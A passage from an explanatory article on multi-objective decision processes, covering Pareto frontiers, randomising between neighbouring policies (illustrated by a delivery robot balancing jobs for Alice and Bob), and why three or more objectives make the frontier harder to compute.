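In April 2026, Luo and Pappas extended this analysis to agents that care about average costs per step, assuming a single recurrent class. They show that neighbouring vertices of the polytope of occupancy measures always differ in the action for only one state. They claim the same for neighbouring vertices of the frontier, but this isn't always true. For example, if the robot hands out a cake every day, and red and green are equally likely, (30,0) and (20,20) are neighbours on the frontier but again differ in the plan for both colours.

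If two neighbouring policies do differ in one state, the agent can reach every point on the edge between them by randomising in that state alone. Luo and Pappas give the probability in closed form. Suppose the agent wants the average result b·(policy 1) + (1 − b)·(policy 2), and let v1 and v2 be the shares of time that it spends in the state under each policy. Whenever it reaches the state, it should choose policy 1's action with probability

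b·v1 / (b·v1 + (1 − b)·v2).

For example, a delivery robot can do a job for Alice that takes one step, or a job for Bob that takes three, and returns to the depot after each job. If it always works for Alice, it makes a decision at every step, so v1 = 1. If it always works for Bob, it makes one every three steps, so v2 = 1/3. Choosing each job with equal probability would give Bob three quarters of the robot's time. To spend half its time on each principal, the robot should choose Alice's job with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4.

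With K objectives, mixing at most K deterministic policies is enough to reach any efficient point. An efficient point lies on a face with at most K − 1 dimensions, so by Carathéodory's theorem it is a weighted average of at most K vertices of that face.

A problem's structure can make the frontier easier to compute, as it does for the remote sensor. Each vertex of the sensor's frontier has many neighbours, but the efficient deterministic policies differ only in the age at which they transmit, so Luo and Pappas need to check only the neighbours with the next lower and next higher age. They therefore find the exact frontier without solving any MDPs. They also consider a sensor whose transmission cost rises in an S-shaped curve instead of in proportion to the number of transmissions. The policy with the lowest overall cost then lies on an edge, so no weighted sum would single it out.

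### Why three principals are harder

With two principals, sorting the efficient pairs from best to worst for Alice also sorts them from worst to best for Bob. Each vertex therefore has at most two neighbours on the frontier, and the weights perpendicular to the line between two efficient pairs are always positive.

Neither fact carries over to three principals. Przybylski and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of assigning four jobs to four workers when there are three kinds of cost to minimise. Minimising each kind alone gives the triples (11,11,14), (15,9,17) and (19,14,10). The weights perpendicular to the plane through these points are proportional to (−1,40,28), one of which is negative. Solving with these weights returns one of the same three points, and reversing all the signs returns a dominated one, so the search stops without finding (13,16,11). Yet for the weights (1,1,3),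 that point has the lowest total of all, 62, compared with 64, 75 and 63 for the other three.

Aneja and Nair already considered a third objective, delivery time, and *A note on bi-criteria transportation problems* later corrected a fault in that part of their method. According to Przybylski and colleagues, the first general methods for three or more objectives appeared only in 2010. One of them divides the possible weights into regions, one for each vertex. For two principals, the regions are intervals between thresholds, as in the tables for the cake. For three, they are polygons that together fill a triangle, and the algorithm has to find their shapes while it is still looking for the vertices.

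With three principals, a list of vertices is also no longer enough to describe the frontier, because we can't just join neighbouring vertices by straight lines as we can with two. Li and colleagues give an example in which a vertex belongs to only one efficient edge and no efficient face. Their algorithm therefore tests the faces and then, where necessary, their edges. A face or edge is efficient if some nonnegative combination of the normals of the facets that meet there has only positive components. We can check this with a small linear programme.

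Grids of weights scale even worse with the number of principals. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two principals, 66 for three and 43,758 for nine.

Many recent methods therefore aim for a good approximation. Some train a single neural network that takes the weights as input and returns a policy, as in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026). Li and colleagues object that such methods still have to sample the space of weights. In *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that their method outperforms other recent ones on tasks with up to nine objectives. The method in *Divide and Conquer*, by Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), repeatedly calls a single-objective solver and, after each step, gives an upper bound on the distance to any Pareto-optimal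 solution not yet found.
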